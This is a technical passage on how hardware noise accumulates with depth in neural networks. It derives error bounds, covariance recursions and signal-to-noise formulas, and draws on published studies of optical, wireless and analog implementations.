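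Some layers can also amplify the error without making the bound grow exponentially. Pham (2008), in *Analysis of Discrete and Hybrid Stochastic Systems by Nonlinear Contraction Theory*, studied noisy systems that alternate between periods of amplification and sudden contractions over time. The same mathematics applies to networks if we treat time steps as layers. Pham multiplied the factors by which one full cycle changes the mean squared deviation. His bound levels off if the product is below 1, grows linearly if it equals 1 and grows exponentially if it is larger. In a network whose layers alternate between gains of 2 and 0.4, the product is 0.8. With noise of length 0.1 per layer, the bound settles at 1.5 after each amplifying layer and 0.7 after each contracting one.

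Pham's theorem also allows a different measure of distance at each step, which can lower the gains. In the two-layer example from the previous section, where the second layer undoes the stretching of the first, both gains are 2 in the Euclidean norm. If we halve the first coordinate and double the second when measuring distances in the first layer's output, both gains become 1, and the bound on the effect of the input noise falls from 0.566 to 0.141, the true value for the input (1, 1).

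### Adding squares instead of lengths

The triangle inequality adds the lengths of the old deviation and the new noise as if they pointed in the same direction, but independent random vectors almost never do. Vershynin shows that two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√d. For 100 neurons the cosine is 0.1, so the angle is about 6 degrees from a right angle. The lengths of perpendicular vectors combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so two noise vectors of length 0.1 have a sum of length about 0.14, while the triangle inequality gives a bound of 0.2.

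We can make this precise for the whole network. Fix an input, and let D_ℓ = φ_ℓ(ũ_ℓ) − φ_ℓ(u_ℓ) be the deviation just after the activation of layer ℓ, before the layer adds m_ℓ. Then

e_ℓ² = ‖D_ℓ + m_ℓ‖² = ‖D_ℓ‖² + 2D_ℓ·m_ℓ + ‖m_ℓ‖².

D_ℓ depends only on noise that entered earlier, so it is independent of m_ℓ. The average of D_ℓ·m_ℓ is therefore the product of their averages, which is zero because m_ℓ has mean zero. The average of D_ℓ does not have to be zero, which matters because a nonlinear activation usually shifts the average of a noisy signal.

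The Lipschitz constant limits the remaining term, since ‖D_ℓ‖² ≤ a_ℓ²‖W_ℓ(h̃_{ℓ−1} − h_{ℓ−1}) + n_ℓ‖². Expanding this square produces another cross term, which vanishes on average for the same reason. With E for the average over the noise, the result is the mean-square recursion:

E[e_ℓ²] ≤ g_ℓ² E[e_{ℓ−1}²] + a_ℓ² E[‖n_ℓ‖²] + E[‖m_ℓ‖²].

For the tanh layer in the previous section, adding the lengths gave 0.134 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.164. If the same figures are root-mean-square lengths, adding their squares and taking the square root gives √(0.134² + 0.02² + 0.01²) = 0.136.

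For L layers with equal gains and only m_ℓ present, the recursion gives another geometric series:

√E[e_L²] ≤ σ√d √((g^{2L} − 1)/(g² − 1)),

or σ√(dL) if g = 1. For the worked example this is 0.22 at g = 0.9, 0.32 at g = 1, 5.2 at g = 1.5 and 59 at g = 2.

Adding squares instead of lengths reduces the bound by the largest factor at g = 1, where the bound now grows with the square root of the depth. That factor is √L, or 3.2 for ten layers. At g = 2 it is only 1.7 for ten layers, because a few early layers dominate both sums. The greatest depth at which the bound stays at or below 1.0 rises from 10 to 100 layers at g = 1, but only from 4 to 5 at g = 1.5 and from 3 to 4 at g = 2. With independence between layers, the bound still grows exponentially with depth when the gain is above 1.

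The mean-square bound is exact when every layer rotates its input and multiplies it by g, with no nonlinearity. All directions then grow equally, so every inequality in the derivation becomes an equality. A tighter bound must therefore use more information about a network than its worst-case gains. For linear networks, this information is in the covariance matrix of the noise.

The mean-square recursion requires noise that has zero mean and is independent between layers. The noise need not be Gaussian or independent across the neurons of a layer. A fixed offset gives the noise a nonzero mean, and clamping at zero can do the same. A slow fluctuation in a laser that feeds several layers makes the noise in those layers dependent. If ten layers with identity weights all add the same vector of length 0.1, the output deviation is exactly 1.0, the sum of the ten lengths.

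Pham derived both kinds of bound for contracting systems with fresh Gaussian noise at every step. His limit on the mean-square distance between a noisy and a noiseless run is C/(1 − β), where C is the mean squared length of the noise and β is the square of the gain g. With a root-mean-square noise length of 0.1 and g = 0.9, the root-mean-square deviation never exceeds 0.23, however many layers there are. For two noisy runs with independent noise, the mean-square limit is twice as large. An engineer whose hardware cannot run without noise can therefore compare two runs on the same input, using a bound on their root-mean-square distance that is √2 times as large, or 0.45 instead of 0.32 for the worked example at g = 1.

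### How much the deviation varies between runs

The output deviation is a Lipschitz function of all the noise in the network. When that noise is Gaussian and independent across neurons and layers, the concentration inequality for Lipschitz functions therefore rules out frequent large deviations, such as one run in fifty deviating by 3 when the average deviation is 0.3.

To see this, keep the input fixed and change the noise vectors from m_1, …, m_L to m_1′, …, m_L′. The derivation of the error bound applies equally to two noisy networks, so the output moves by at most

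Σ_k G_k‖m_k − m_k′‖, with G_k = g_{k+1}g_{k+2}⋯g_L.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most S times the length of the vector formed by stacking all the differences m_k − m_k′, where S = √(Σ_k G_k²). As a function of standard normal variables, the deviation therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most σS. *Statistical mechanics of mean-field disordered systems* (2023) describes how such a function stays near its mean, with a standard deviation of the order of its Lipschitz constant. In the worked example at g = 1, σS is 0.032, a tenth of the mean-square bound.

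The mean-square recursion limits the mean deviation to σS√d, so for any fixed input

P(e_L ≥ σS(√d + t)) ≤ exp(−t²/2).

This is the inequality for a single noise vector with σS in place of σ. A 99% guarantee requires t = 3.03, which raises the mean-square bound by 30% for 100 neurons but only 3% for 10,000, so the two bounds are close in wide networks.

A guarantee for all inputs at once is harder to get from the mean-square recursion. If someone chose the input after seeing the noise, the incoming deviation would no longer be independent of the fresh noise, and the cross term might not vanish. Adding lengths avoids this problem, since it limits the largest deviation over all inputs for any given noise. That largest deviation is also a Lipschitz function of the noise with constant σS. We can therefore add 3.03σS to the limit on its average, which gives a tighter 99% guarantee than the union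 bound over layers. For the ten-layer example, the limits are:

| What the limit covers | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.5 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, average of the largest deviation | 0.65 | 1.0 | 11.3 | 102 |
| All inputs, 99% of runs, union bound | 0.89 | 1.37 | 15.5 | 140 |
| All inputs, 99% of runs, Lipschitz function | 0.72 | 1.10 | 12.9 | 120 |
| One fixed input, root mean square | 0.22 | 0.32 | 5.2 | 59 |
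| One fixed input, 99% of runs | 0.28 | 0.41 | 6.7 | 77 |

For a finite set of inputs, the union bound gives a limit between the one for a single input and the one for every possible input. To cover 10,000 test images with 99% probability, the limit may fail on each image with a probability of at most one in a million, so t = 5.26. At g = 1, the limit is 0.41 for one image, 0.48 for all 10,000, and 1.10 for every possible input.

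Noise shared by all neurons in a layer leaves the mean-square bound unchanged but makes the Lipschitz constant √d times larger, because one random number moves all d neurons together. In the worked example at g = 1, this raises the 99% limit for a fixed input from 0.41 to 1.28. Two devices with the same average noise power can therefore differ threefold in the deviation a designer has to allow for.

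## How does noise accumulate in a linear network, where it can be computed exactly?

The bounds so far use only the worst-case gain of each layer. In a network with linear activations, we can instead calculate the full distribution of the output deviation. A linear activation multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by a fixed factor, so φ_ℓ(u) = D_ℓu, where D_ℓ is a diagonal matrix. Semenova and colleagues chose linear neurons to isolate the effect of the connections on noise, and the linear case also approximates smooth activations when the noise is small. Deep linear networks have little practical use themselves, because a single matrix could replace all their layers.

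### The covariance recursion

Let A_ℓ = D_ℓW_ℓ, and let δ_ℓ = h̃_ℓ − h_ℓ be the deviation as a vector, so that e_ℓ is its length. Subtracting the noiseless layer from the noisy one gives

δ_ℓ = A_ℓδ_{ℓ−1} + D_ℓn_ℓ + m_ℓ.

This is an equality, so it stays exact however many layers the network has. The deviation is Gaussian at every layer because a matrix times a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, and so is a sum of independent Gaussian vectors. Its mean is zero, so the noisy outputs are centered on the noise-free output. The input x doesn't appear in the equation, so a given set of noise vectors causes the same deviation for every input.

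A Gaussian vector with mean zero is fully described by its covariance matrix, here C_ℓ. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual neurons, and the other entries measure how strongly two neurons deviate together. The sum of the diagonal entries is the mean squared output deviation. Kosmella and colleagues derive the recursion

C_ℓ = A_ℓC_{ℓ−1}A_ℓᵀ + D_ℓCov(n_ℓ)D_ℓᵀ + Cov(m_ℓ), with C_0 = Cov(m_0),

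where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The first term is the inherited noise after the weights and the activation have acted on it. The second is the fresh noise from before the activation, which only the activation rescales. The third is the noise added after the activation, which enters unchanged. The three terms simply add because the noise sources are independent.

The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix can affect the total noise even if every neuron's own noise is independent. Suppose three layers all use the matrix with rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 1), whose mean-square gain is 1, and each layer adds noise of variance σ² to both neurons. The mean squared deviation is 2σ² after the first layer and 4σ² after the second, as a gain of 1 predicts. The second layer's two neurons share some of the noise they inherit, which gives them a covariance of 0.48σ². The third layer amplifies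 this shared noise by more than its average gain, so the total reaches 6.77σ² instead of 6σ².

Substituting the recursion into itself gives one term per noise source. If each layer adds only independent noise of variance σ² after its activation, the mean squared deviation is

E[e_L²] = σ²(‖P_1‖_F² + ‖P_2‖_F² + ⋯ + ‖P_L‖_F²), with P_k = A_L⋯A_{k+2}A_{k+1} and P_L = I.

This formula multiplies the matrices and then takes the norm of the product, whereas the error bound multiplies the norms of the separate matrices.

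### The square root of the depth

Suppose the activations leave the signal unchanged and every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Each P_k is then orthogonal too, and C_L = Lσ²I. Each neuron's variance is proportional to depth, so its standard deviation grows as √L. In the worked example, each output neuron has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10 ≈ 0.032. The root-mean-square output deviation is therefore 0.32, which equals the mean-square bound, while the triangle-inequality bound is 1.0.

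The exact distribution also shows that the output deviation stays below 0.37 in 99% of runs. The deviation is the same for every input, so this limit holds for all inputs at once. The corresponding limit from worst-case gains was 1.10. A deviation of 1.0 would require all ten noise vectors to line up after their rotations, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁸.

Some weight matrices with operator norm 1 let less noise accumulate than orthogonal ones do. Semenova and colleagues analysed networks in which every neuron receives the average of the previous layer, so all weights equal 1/d. This matrix also has operator norm 1, so the error bound for the worked example is still 1.0. But averaging 100 independent noise values divides their variance by 100. The remaining noise is the same for all neurons in the next layer, so later averaging can't reduce it. After L layers, each neuron has variance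 σ²(1 + (L − 1)/d), or 1.09σ² in the worked example. The root-mean-square output deviation is only 0.104, and almost all of it comes from noise added in the last layer.

If all neurons in a layer receive the same noise value, averaging does not reduce it. The variances add from layer to layer, and the deviation in the averaging network rises to 0.32. This explains why Semenova and colleagues found correlated noise so much more harmful than uncorrelated noise. Their network has 200 neurons in each hidden layer but only one at the input and one at the output. The hidden layers pass on almost none of their uncorrelated noise, while the input neuron passes its noise to every later layer and the output neuron's noise is not averaged afterward.

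Depth therefore did limited harm in their calculations, where a network needed about 20 layers before its signal-to-noise ratio fell to half that of a network with one hidden layer. We get the same order of magnitude from additive noise alone, in equal correlated and uncorrelated amounts. The input and output neurons contribute two units of variance each, and every hidden layer contributes one, so a network with one hidden layer has 5 units. Halving the ratio requires four times that variance, or 20 units, which takes 16 hidden layers, or 18 layers in all.

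### When the noise levels off

Does the noise keep growing if the network gets deeper and deeper? For identical layers, with A_ℓ = A and the same fresh noise covariance R everywhere, the covariance can settle at a fixed matrix C that satisfies

C = ACAᵀ + R.

Control engineers call this a Lyapunov equation and use it for systems that evolve over time, with time steps in place of layers. A recurrent neural network, which applies the same weights at every time step, is both a deep network and a system of this kind.

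Kosmella and colleagues prove that the covariance converges if ‖D‖_F‖W‖_F < 1. Their proof compares recursions that start from two different covariance matrices. By submultiplicativity, each layer multiplies the Frobenius norm of the difference between the matrices by at most (‖D‖_F‖W‖_F)². Under the condition above, this difference vanishes with depth, and the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees a single limit.

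The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. If W is 0.9 times the 4 × 4 identity matrix and the activations leave the signal unchanged, then ‖W‖_F = 1.8 and ‖D‖_F = 2, so the product is 3.6 and the condition fails. Yet each layer multiplies each neuron's inherited variance by 0.81 and adds σ², so the variance settles at σ²/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26σ². The condition becomes stricter as the network gets wider. For a multiple of the identity with 100 neurons, it requires each layer to shrink the signal more than a hundredfold, although any shrinkage is enough to keep the variance bounded.

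The exact condition for stability depends on the eigenvalues of A. An eigenvector of A is a vector that A only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. The spectral radius is the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues, which may be complex. It determines whether the powers of A eventually shrink or grow, which matters because noise from an early layer is multiplied by a high power of A before it reaches the output. According to Lall's lecture notes *The Kalman filter*, the covariance recursion is stable if and only if A is stable, meaning that its spectral radius is below 1. The covariance then converges to the infinite sum R + ARAᵀ + A²R(A²)ᵀ + ⋯, which is the only solution of the Lyapunov equation, according to *Gaussian Stochastic Processes* (Lall, 2011). If the spectral radius is 1 or more, the noise grows without limit when it reaches every direction, as independent noise in each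 neuron does.

The spectral radius is never larger than the operator norm, which is never larger than the Frobenius norm. The table compares the three conditions for layers that add independent noise of variance σ² to each neuron and leave the weighted sums unchanged. The second matrix comes from Lall's notes.

| Weight matrix | ‖D‖_F‖W‖_F | Operator norm | Spectral radius | Variances in the limit |
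|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 times the 4 × 4 identity | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.26σ² for each neuron |
| Rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.7, 0.6) | 1.9 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 13.35σ² and 11.75σ² |
| Rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) | 14.2 | 10.02 | 0.5 | 297.6σ² and 1.33σ² |

In the second row, the operator norm is just above 1, so even the mean-square bound grows without limit. After 100 layers the bound is 26σ, while the true root-mean-square deviation has settled at 5.0σ.

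Kosmella and colleagues say that a related condition, for networks with duplicated components, may be loose. In their simulations of width 4, dividing ‖D‖_F‖W‖_F by the width gave the right threshold. For a single copy, this rule is exact if the weight matrix is a multiple of the identity, but it can't hold in general. For a 4 × 4 matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1.5 in the top left corner, it would predict convergence, since 2 × 1.5/4 = 0.75 is below 1. But each such layer multiplies the first neuron's variance by 2.25, so the variance doesn't converge.

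### Growth before decay

The third matrix in the table has a spectral radius of only 0.5, but it increases the first neuron's noise variance almost 300-fold. Its second neuron feeds the first with a weight of 10, so a noise value of 1 on the second neuron becomes 10 on the first neuron one layer later. It is still 10 after two layers, then falls to 7.5, 5 and 3.1, and reaches 0.2 after ten. Each layer's noise therefore grows before it decays. The first neuron's accumulated variance rises from σ² after one layer to 101σ² after two, 283σ² after five and 297.6σ² after ten, where it levels off.

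The root-mean-square deviation of both neurons together is then 17σ. The triangle-inequality bound for ten layers is about 1.6 billion σ, because it allows for a tenfold amplification in every layer. *Wireless Physical Neural Networks (WPNNs)* (Hua, Bergel and colleagues, 2026), which treats radio relays and antennas as network layers, warns that operator norms above 1 amplify early noise exponentially. Such norms make exponential growth possible, but it doesn't occur with this matrix.

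Matrices behave this way if their eigenvectors are not perpendicular, and are called non-normal. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, give a continuous-time example in which two components decay at rates 1 and 2, and the second feeds the first with strength α. A disturbance of size 1 in the second component produces a peak of α/4 in the first before both die away. Increasing α raises the peak without limit but doesn't change either decay rate. The two rates differ, so the growth doesn't require a repeated eigenvalue like that of the matrix in the table.

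Eigenvalues alone give a lower limit on the accumulated noise. If they are λ_1, …, λ_d, all smaller than 1 in magnitude, the total variance settles at no less than σ² times the sum of 1/(1 − |λ_i|²), and only normal matrices attain this value. The review *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) gives the continuous-time version. For the third matrix, the lower limit is 2.7σ², while the actual total is 299σ². The spectral radius therefore determines whether the noise settles, but not at what level. *Failure of linear control in noisy coupled map lattices* points out that noise of any strength stays limited in a purely linear system with a spectral radius below 1, because the equations contain no noise level above which it would diverge.

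The spectral-radius test applies only when the same matrix repeats. If layers alternate between the third matrix and its transpose, each layer still has a spectral radius of 0.5. But the noise that one layer amplifies most leaves it in the direction that the next layer stretches most, so every pair of layers amplifies some noise about 100 times. When layers differ, as they do in most feed-forward networks, small spectral radii don't guarantee that the noise levels off. It is guaranteed to level off if all worst-case gains stay below a common value less than 1.

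### Error relative to the signal

All these figures measure absolute error, but the signal-to-noise ratio is often more informative, because a classifier that picks the largest output makes the same choice if every output and its noise double. Multiplying a layer's weights by 10 multiplies both the signal and the incoming noise by 10, which leaves their ratio unchanged but makes the signal larger relative to the noise that later layers add.

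For a chain of single neurons, this gives a simple formula. Let s_k be the size of the signal after layer k and σ_k the standard deviation of the noise added there. The later layers amplify both by the same factor, so their ratio at the output is still σ_k/s_k. The contributions are independent, so their squares add:

1/SNR² = (σ_0/s_0)² + (σ_1/s_1)² + ⋯ + (σ_L/s_L)².

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio at the output. The table applies the formula to ten layers with a noiseless input of size 1 and noise of 0.01 added after each layer.

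| Gains | Output signal | Output noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every layer | 1 | 0.032 | 32 |
| 10 in the first layer, then 1 | 10 | 0.032 | 316 |
| 1 in nine layers, then 10 | 10 | 0.30 | 33 |
| 2 in every layer | 1,024 | 5.9 | 173 |
| 0.5 in every layer | 0.00098 | 0.012 | 0.08 |

The chain that halves its signal in every layer has the smallest absolute error, even though its signal is lost in the noise. Doubling the signal in every layer produces the largest absolute error but a better signal-to-noise ratio than a gain of 1. A gain of 10 improves the ratio tenfold in the first layer but hardly at all in the last.

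Radio engineers have used the same principle since 1944, when Harald Friis of Bell Labs published a formula for amplifiers connected in series. IEEE's *Noise figure* gives it as

F = F_1 + (F_2 − 1)/G_1 + (F_3 − 1)/(G_1G_2) + ⋯.

The noise factor F is the signal-to-noise ratio at the input divided by the signal-to-noise ratio at the output. These are ratios of powers, so they are the squares of the ratios used here. Each G is also a power gain, the square of the gain in the table. F_k is the noise factor of stage k alone, measured with a standard noise source at 290 kelvin. Friis's formula comes from dividing the formula for the chain of neurons by its first term, which is the noise already present at the input.

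Three stages with a noise factor of 2 and a power gain of 1 have a total noise factor of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the first two stages each have a power gain of 100, the total is 2.01, barely more than the first stage alone. Receiver designers therefore put a low-noise, high-gain amplifier as early in the chain as possible. Losses have the opposite effect. An attenuator that passes half the power has a noise factor of 2 and doubles the contribution of the next stage. The same problem occurs in an optical network that splits its light among many neurons without amplifying it.

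Friis's formula describes a single channel, but in a layer with many neurons, signal and noise can point in different directions, and the weights can amplify one more than the other. The averaging network is a favourable case because a signal common to all neurons passes at full strength while independent noise shrinks. The same averaging would destroy a signal carried by the differences between neurons.

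Hardware also limits how far early gain can help, because detectors, modulators and amplifiers have a maximum signal. If the signal cannot exceed s, a linear chain does best by keeping it at s after every layer. With noise σ per layer, the signal-to-noise ratio after L layers is then s/(σ√L), which halves whenever the depth quadruples. Ferreira de Lima and colleagues reach the same conclusion for photonic neurons, where the ratio falls to zero in an endless chain if the modulators are completely linear.

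They propose testing this on a single neuron by feeding its output back to its input with a weight of 1. Each trip around the loop acts as one more layer, so one device can stand in for a chain of any length. Earlier experiments with such loops showed that a pulse could keep re-exciting the neuron, but did not examine how the noise built up.

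## How does noise accumulate when the activations are nonlinear?

The covariance recursion is exact for a linear layer because the layer transforms a deviation the same way whatever the signal. With a nonlinear activation, the effect on a deviation depends on the signal. Tanh passes a small deviation almost unchanged when the neuron's weighted sum is near 0, but shrinks it by 93% when the weighted sum is 2, because the slope there is only 0.07. The output noise then depends on the input, is no longer exactly Gaussian and can have a nonzero mean, so researchers approximate the variance and check the result by simulation.

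### The variance formula

Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021) track the average noise variance from layer to layer in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*. They start from a linear approximation of the activation φ. If a neuron's weighted sum u has a small noise variance v, its output has a noise variance of about φ′(u)²v, where φ′ is the slope of φ.

Let v_ℓ be the noise variance of a typical weighted sum in layer ℓ, and s_ℓ² the mean squared slope of that layer's activations. Each neuron adds its own noise of variance σ² after the activation, and the whole layer shares a further noise value of variance σ_c². For additive noise, their formula is then

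v_{ℓ+1} ≈ dη(s_ℓ²v_ℓ + σ²) + d²μ²σ_c²,

where μ is the mean of the weights in W_{ℓ+1} and η is the mean of their squares. If all layers have width d, dη equals ‖W‖_F²/d, the mean-square gain of the weight matrix.

The two kinds of noise depend on different statistics of the weights. In a weighted sum, the variances of independent noise values add, each scaled by its squared weight, while a shared noise value is multiplied by the sum of the weights. In the averaging network of the previous section, every weight is 1/d, so averaging reduces only the independent noise, whose variance is multiplied by dη = 1/d, while the variance of the shared noise is multiplied by d²μ² = 1.

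If a neuron has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, then dη = 1 and independent noise keeps its variance. But d²μ² = 100, so the variance of shared noise is multiplied by 100. If half the weights are 0.1 and half are −0.1, dη is still 1, but the shared noise cancels because the weights sum to zero.

The 100 weights into a neuron rarely cancel exactly. If their signs are random, the square of their sum averages 1, so shared noise passes through as strongly as independent noise does. The formula wrongly predicts almost no shared noise in this case because it uses the mean over the whole matrix, which is close to zero.

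Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks*, reduce this error by also averaging the weights separately for each output neuron. They compare two small convolutional networks that recognise handwritten digits with test accuracies of 92.3% and 92.1%. Under the same shared noise, the networks' output variances differ by orders of magnitude. Each output receives 3,380 signals, so a mean weight of 0.001 multiplies a shared additive fluctuation by 3.4, and one of 0.01 multiplies it by 34. Accuracy without noise is therefore a poor guide to how well a network withstands a fluctuating supply voltage.

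Nonlinear activations also make shared noise less uniform across neurons. When the same fluctuation reaches every weighted sum in a layer, it passes through neurons on the steep part of their activation curve but almost disappears in saturated ones. Semenova and colleagues consider this an advantage of nonlinearity, since correlated noise did the most damage in their linear networks. But the fluctuations still come from a single source, so later weights can add them up again.

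### A twelve-layer test

To see the effect of depth, Semenova and colleagues simulated a 12-layer network in which every neuron receives the average of the previous layer's outputs. Each neuron adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.014. The activation is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. It is steepest at an input of 0.5, where its slope is α/2 for an adjustable parameter α.

With these weights, the neurons in a layer share almost all the noise they inherit from earlier layers, so each layer multiplies the variance of that noise by the squared slope of the activation. At α = 2, where the slope never exceeds 1, the variance stayed essentially the same in all layers. At α = 3, where the slope reaches 1.5, the variance grew quickly at first, then slowed and levelled off. With steeper activations, the variance reached a higher limit in fewer layers. The linear approximation diverged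 from the simulation at α = 3, and following the simulation more closely required a Taylor series with terms up to the 15th order.

The error bound has the same threshold. The averaging matrix has operator norm 1, so the worst-case gain is α/2. When α exceeds 2, the bound grows exponentially and, unlike the real noise, never levels off.

Without noise or biases, this network applies one curve repeatedly to a single number. At α = 3, any starting value above 0.5 moves towards 0.87 and any value below 0.5 moves towards 0.13. Small deviations from 0.5 grow by a factor of 1.5 per layer, so when the input is exactly 0.5, noise determines within roughly ten layers which of the two values the network reaches. The standard deviation of the output over many runs is then 0.37. An input of 0.6 is seven of the noise's standard deviations from the midpoint and ends near 0.87 in almost every run. The curve's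 slope near 0.87 is 0.44, so each layer shrinks the noise it inherits. For other values of α, the same calculation gives a limiting variance of 1/4 − 1/α² for an input at the midpoint, which rises with α as in the simulations.

Noise can therefore grow exponentially, but only for some inputs and only until the activations saturate. Hua and colleagues warn of exponential amplification in wireless networks, and they likewise derive it for activations that are approximately linear around the operating point.

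Semenova and colleagues conclude that a slope below 1 stops noise from accumulating and keeps the signal-to-noise ratio of a deep network close to that of a single neuron. This result is weaker than it sounds, because their ratio divides the average output by its standard deviation and so stays high if all outputs are close to 0.5. This happens at α = 2, where inputs between 0 and 1 lead to outputs between 0.35 and 0.65 after ten nonlinear layers. The noise has not grown, but the differences between inputs have shrunk to less than a third. Larger weights would restore those differences but also amplify the noise.

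### Three trained networks

Whether noise builds up in a trained network depends on the weights as well as the activation's slope. The variance formula multiplies the noise inherited from earlier layers by dηs², so large weights can make the noise grow even when the slope is small.

Semenova and colleagues tested the formula on three networks with sigmoid activations and two hidden layers of 200 neurons. They trained all three without noise and added noise afterwards. The first network recognises handwritten digits with an error of about 1%, and the second recognises items of clothing with a test error of 10%. The third predicts the next value of a chaotic time series from the previous 100 values. For all three, the predicted signal-to-noise ratio at the output agreed well with the simulation.

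The prediction uses the statistics of the weights and biases and the distribution of the weighted sums in each layer, but not the individual weights. The distribution was fitted with a flexible curve; a plain uniform or normal distribution gave the right general shape but a poorer match. An engineer could therefore estimate a planned chip's noise by training a software model with the same activation and noise levels, even if the final weights differ.

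These networks are too shallow to test how noise accumulates over many layers. The formula for trained networks also treats noise from earlier layers as independent between neurons, but in a deep network, neurons that receive the same noisy signals have correlated errors.

### Wide networks with random weights

Deep-learning theorists arrived at the same gain while studying untrained networks. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/d. In a wide layer, the weighted sums are then approximately Gaussian with some variance q. A small difference between two signals has its variance multiplied at each layer by

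χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)²],

where z is a standard normal number. For random weights dη is close to σ_w², so χ is the factor dηs² from the variance formula.

The layers pull similar signals together when χ is below 1, and push them apart until they are only partly correlated when χ is above 1. If each layer adds new noise of variance σ², the accumulated noise variance settles at σ²/(1 − χ) when χ is below 1, which is 5σ² at χ = 0.8. At χ = 1, the accumulated variance grows in proportion to depth, as long as the noise is small compared with the signal.

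ReLU networks usually start training at χ = 1, because the standard choice, He initialisation, sets σ_w² = 2, and the mean squared slope is 1/2 when half of the neurons are active on average. With these weights, the worked example has a root-mean-square output deviation of about 0.32, the same as a linear network of rotations.

In *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018) simulated random networks with noise of standard deviation 1 in every layer. The variance of the weighted sums settled at a new stable value with tanh but kept growing with ReLU and He initialisation, which they describe as the signal exploding.

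The recursion for this case is q_ℓ = q_{ℓ−1} + 2σ², so the variance grows linearly with depth, not exponentially. With σ = 0.01, a variance of 1 would take 5,000 layers to double. Smaller weights stop the growth, but without biases they also shrink the signal at every layer, so only noise remains in the limit of infinite depth.

Schoenholz and colleagues also considered passing the same input through a network twice with different dropout noise. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random fraction of the neurons to zero and scales up the rest. The correlation between the two passes falls with depth until it reaches a fixed value below 1. For a ReLU network that drops 1% of its neurons, the formula of Pretorius and colleagues gives a final correlation of 0.90. The distance between the two passes is then 44% of the signal's length, compared with 14% from a single layer's dropout. In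 a linear network the correlation would fall to zero. ReLU prevents this because its outputs are never negative, so any two signals point partly in the same direction.

*Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) calculates how this final correlation c depends on the dropout rate when χ = 1. For weak dropout, 1 − c is proportional to the square root of the dropout rate if the activation is smooth, and to the dropout rate to the power 2/3 if the activation has a kink, as ReLU does.

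The derivation for smooth activations depends only on how much one layer's noise lowers a perfect correlation. For additive noise this amount is σ_w²σ²/q, so the square-root law should also apply to tanh networks with additive noise. Reducing σ tenfold would then bring two noisy runs only about three times closer together. However, this applies to very deep networks. With signals of size 1 and σ = 0.01, the correlation would take on the order of a hundred layers to settle, and up to ten layers the noise still follows the ordinary square-root law.

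### An error that averaging does not remove

In a linear network, averaging many runs on the same input recovers the noiseless output. In a nonlinear network it generally doesn't. A ReLU neuron shifts the average just as clamping an optical signal at zero does. If its weighted sum is exactly 0 and the noise on it is σz, its average output is

σE[max(0, z)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ,

although its noiseless output is 0. With σ = 0.01, even the average of a million runs would be 0.004.

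For this reason, Kosmella and colleagues average the copies in their design layer by layer instead of averaging the outputs of several whole networks. Venturi, in *Deep learning with stochastic neural networks*, describes the same effect as a change in the function the network computes. Averaging over noise after the first layer replaces the function computed by the later layers with a smoothed version. Venturi also proposes choosing the noise distribution so that a trained network, with its weights unchanged, approximates a different function on average.

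For ReLU, the shift in the average output is large only when the weighted sum is near zero. It falls to 0.08σ when the weighted sum is σ from zero and to less than 0.01σ at 2σ. A smooth activation φ shifts the average by about σ²φ″(u)/2, where φ″ is its second derivative. For tanh with σ = 0.01, this is at most 0.00004, about a hundredth of the shift for a ReLU neuron at zero.

Small shifts in the average outputs of ReLU neurons can add up because they are all positive. For example, 100 ReLU neurons might each have a weighted sum of zero plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the next layer gives each neuron a weight of 0.1, the shifts add up to 0.040, while the random parts largely average out and leave a standard deviation of 0.006.

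Real weighted sums are more spread out. If they follow a standard normal distribution, the total shift is only 0.0002, or 3% of the random noise. But the shift grows with σ², while the random noise grows with σ. At σ = 0.1, close to the highest estimates for optical hardware, the shift is 0.02, more than a quarter of the random noise.

### Noise before and after a sigmoid

In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) tested whether it matters if noise enters before or after the activation. They trained sigmoid networks without noise to recognise handwritten digits, then added noise to one hidden layer at a time.

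In a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, additive noise after the sigmoid had little effect on accuracy up to a standard deviation of about 0.14. At 1.4, it reduced accuracy from about 94% to 32%. The same noise before the sigmoid reduced accuracy much less, at every depth and width tested.

The difference arises because the sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, so it reduces the variance of any input noise at least 16-fold. For example, noise might have a standard deviation of 0.14 before the sigmoid and at most 0.035 after it. Strong noise shrinks by a larger factor, because the output stays between 0 and 1 and its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5.

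The range of the signal also explains how additive and multiplicative noise of the same nominal strength compare, because multiplicative noise is proportional to the signal. After the sigmoid, where the signal is at most 1, multiplicative noise was less harmful than additive noise. Before the sigmoid, where the weighted sums can be much larger than 1, it was more harmful.

Noise added after the sigmoid reduced accuracy most in the first hidden layer and least in the last. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to growth of the variance, because the factor dη exceeded 1 for every weight matrix in their networks. They report that they could not find a network in which it was below 1.

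In Semenova and colleagues' formula, the gain includes both dη and the mean squared slope of the activation, which is at most 1/16 for a sigmoid. The table applies this formula to the weights between hidden layers, using Maksimov and colleagues' published values. When two layers differ in width, d is the width of the earlier one.

| Hidden layers | Weights leading into | dη | Gain including the sigmoid, at most |
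|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | second hidden layer | 17.3 | 1.08 |
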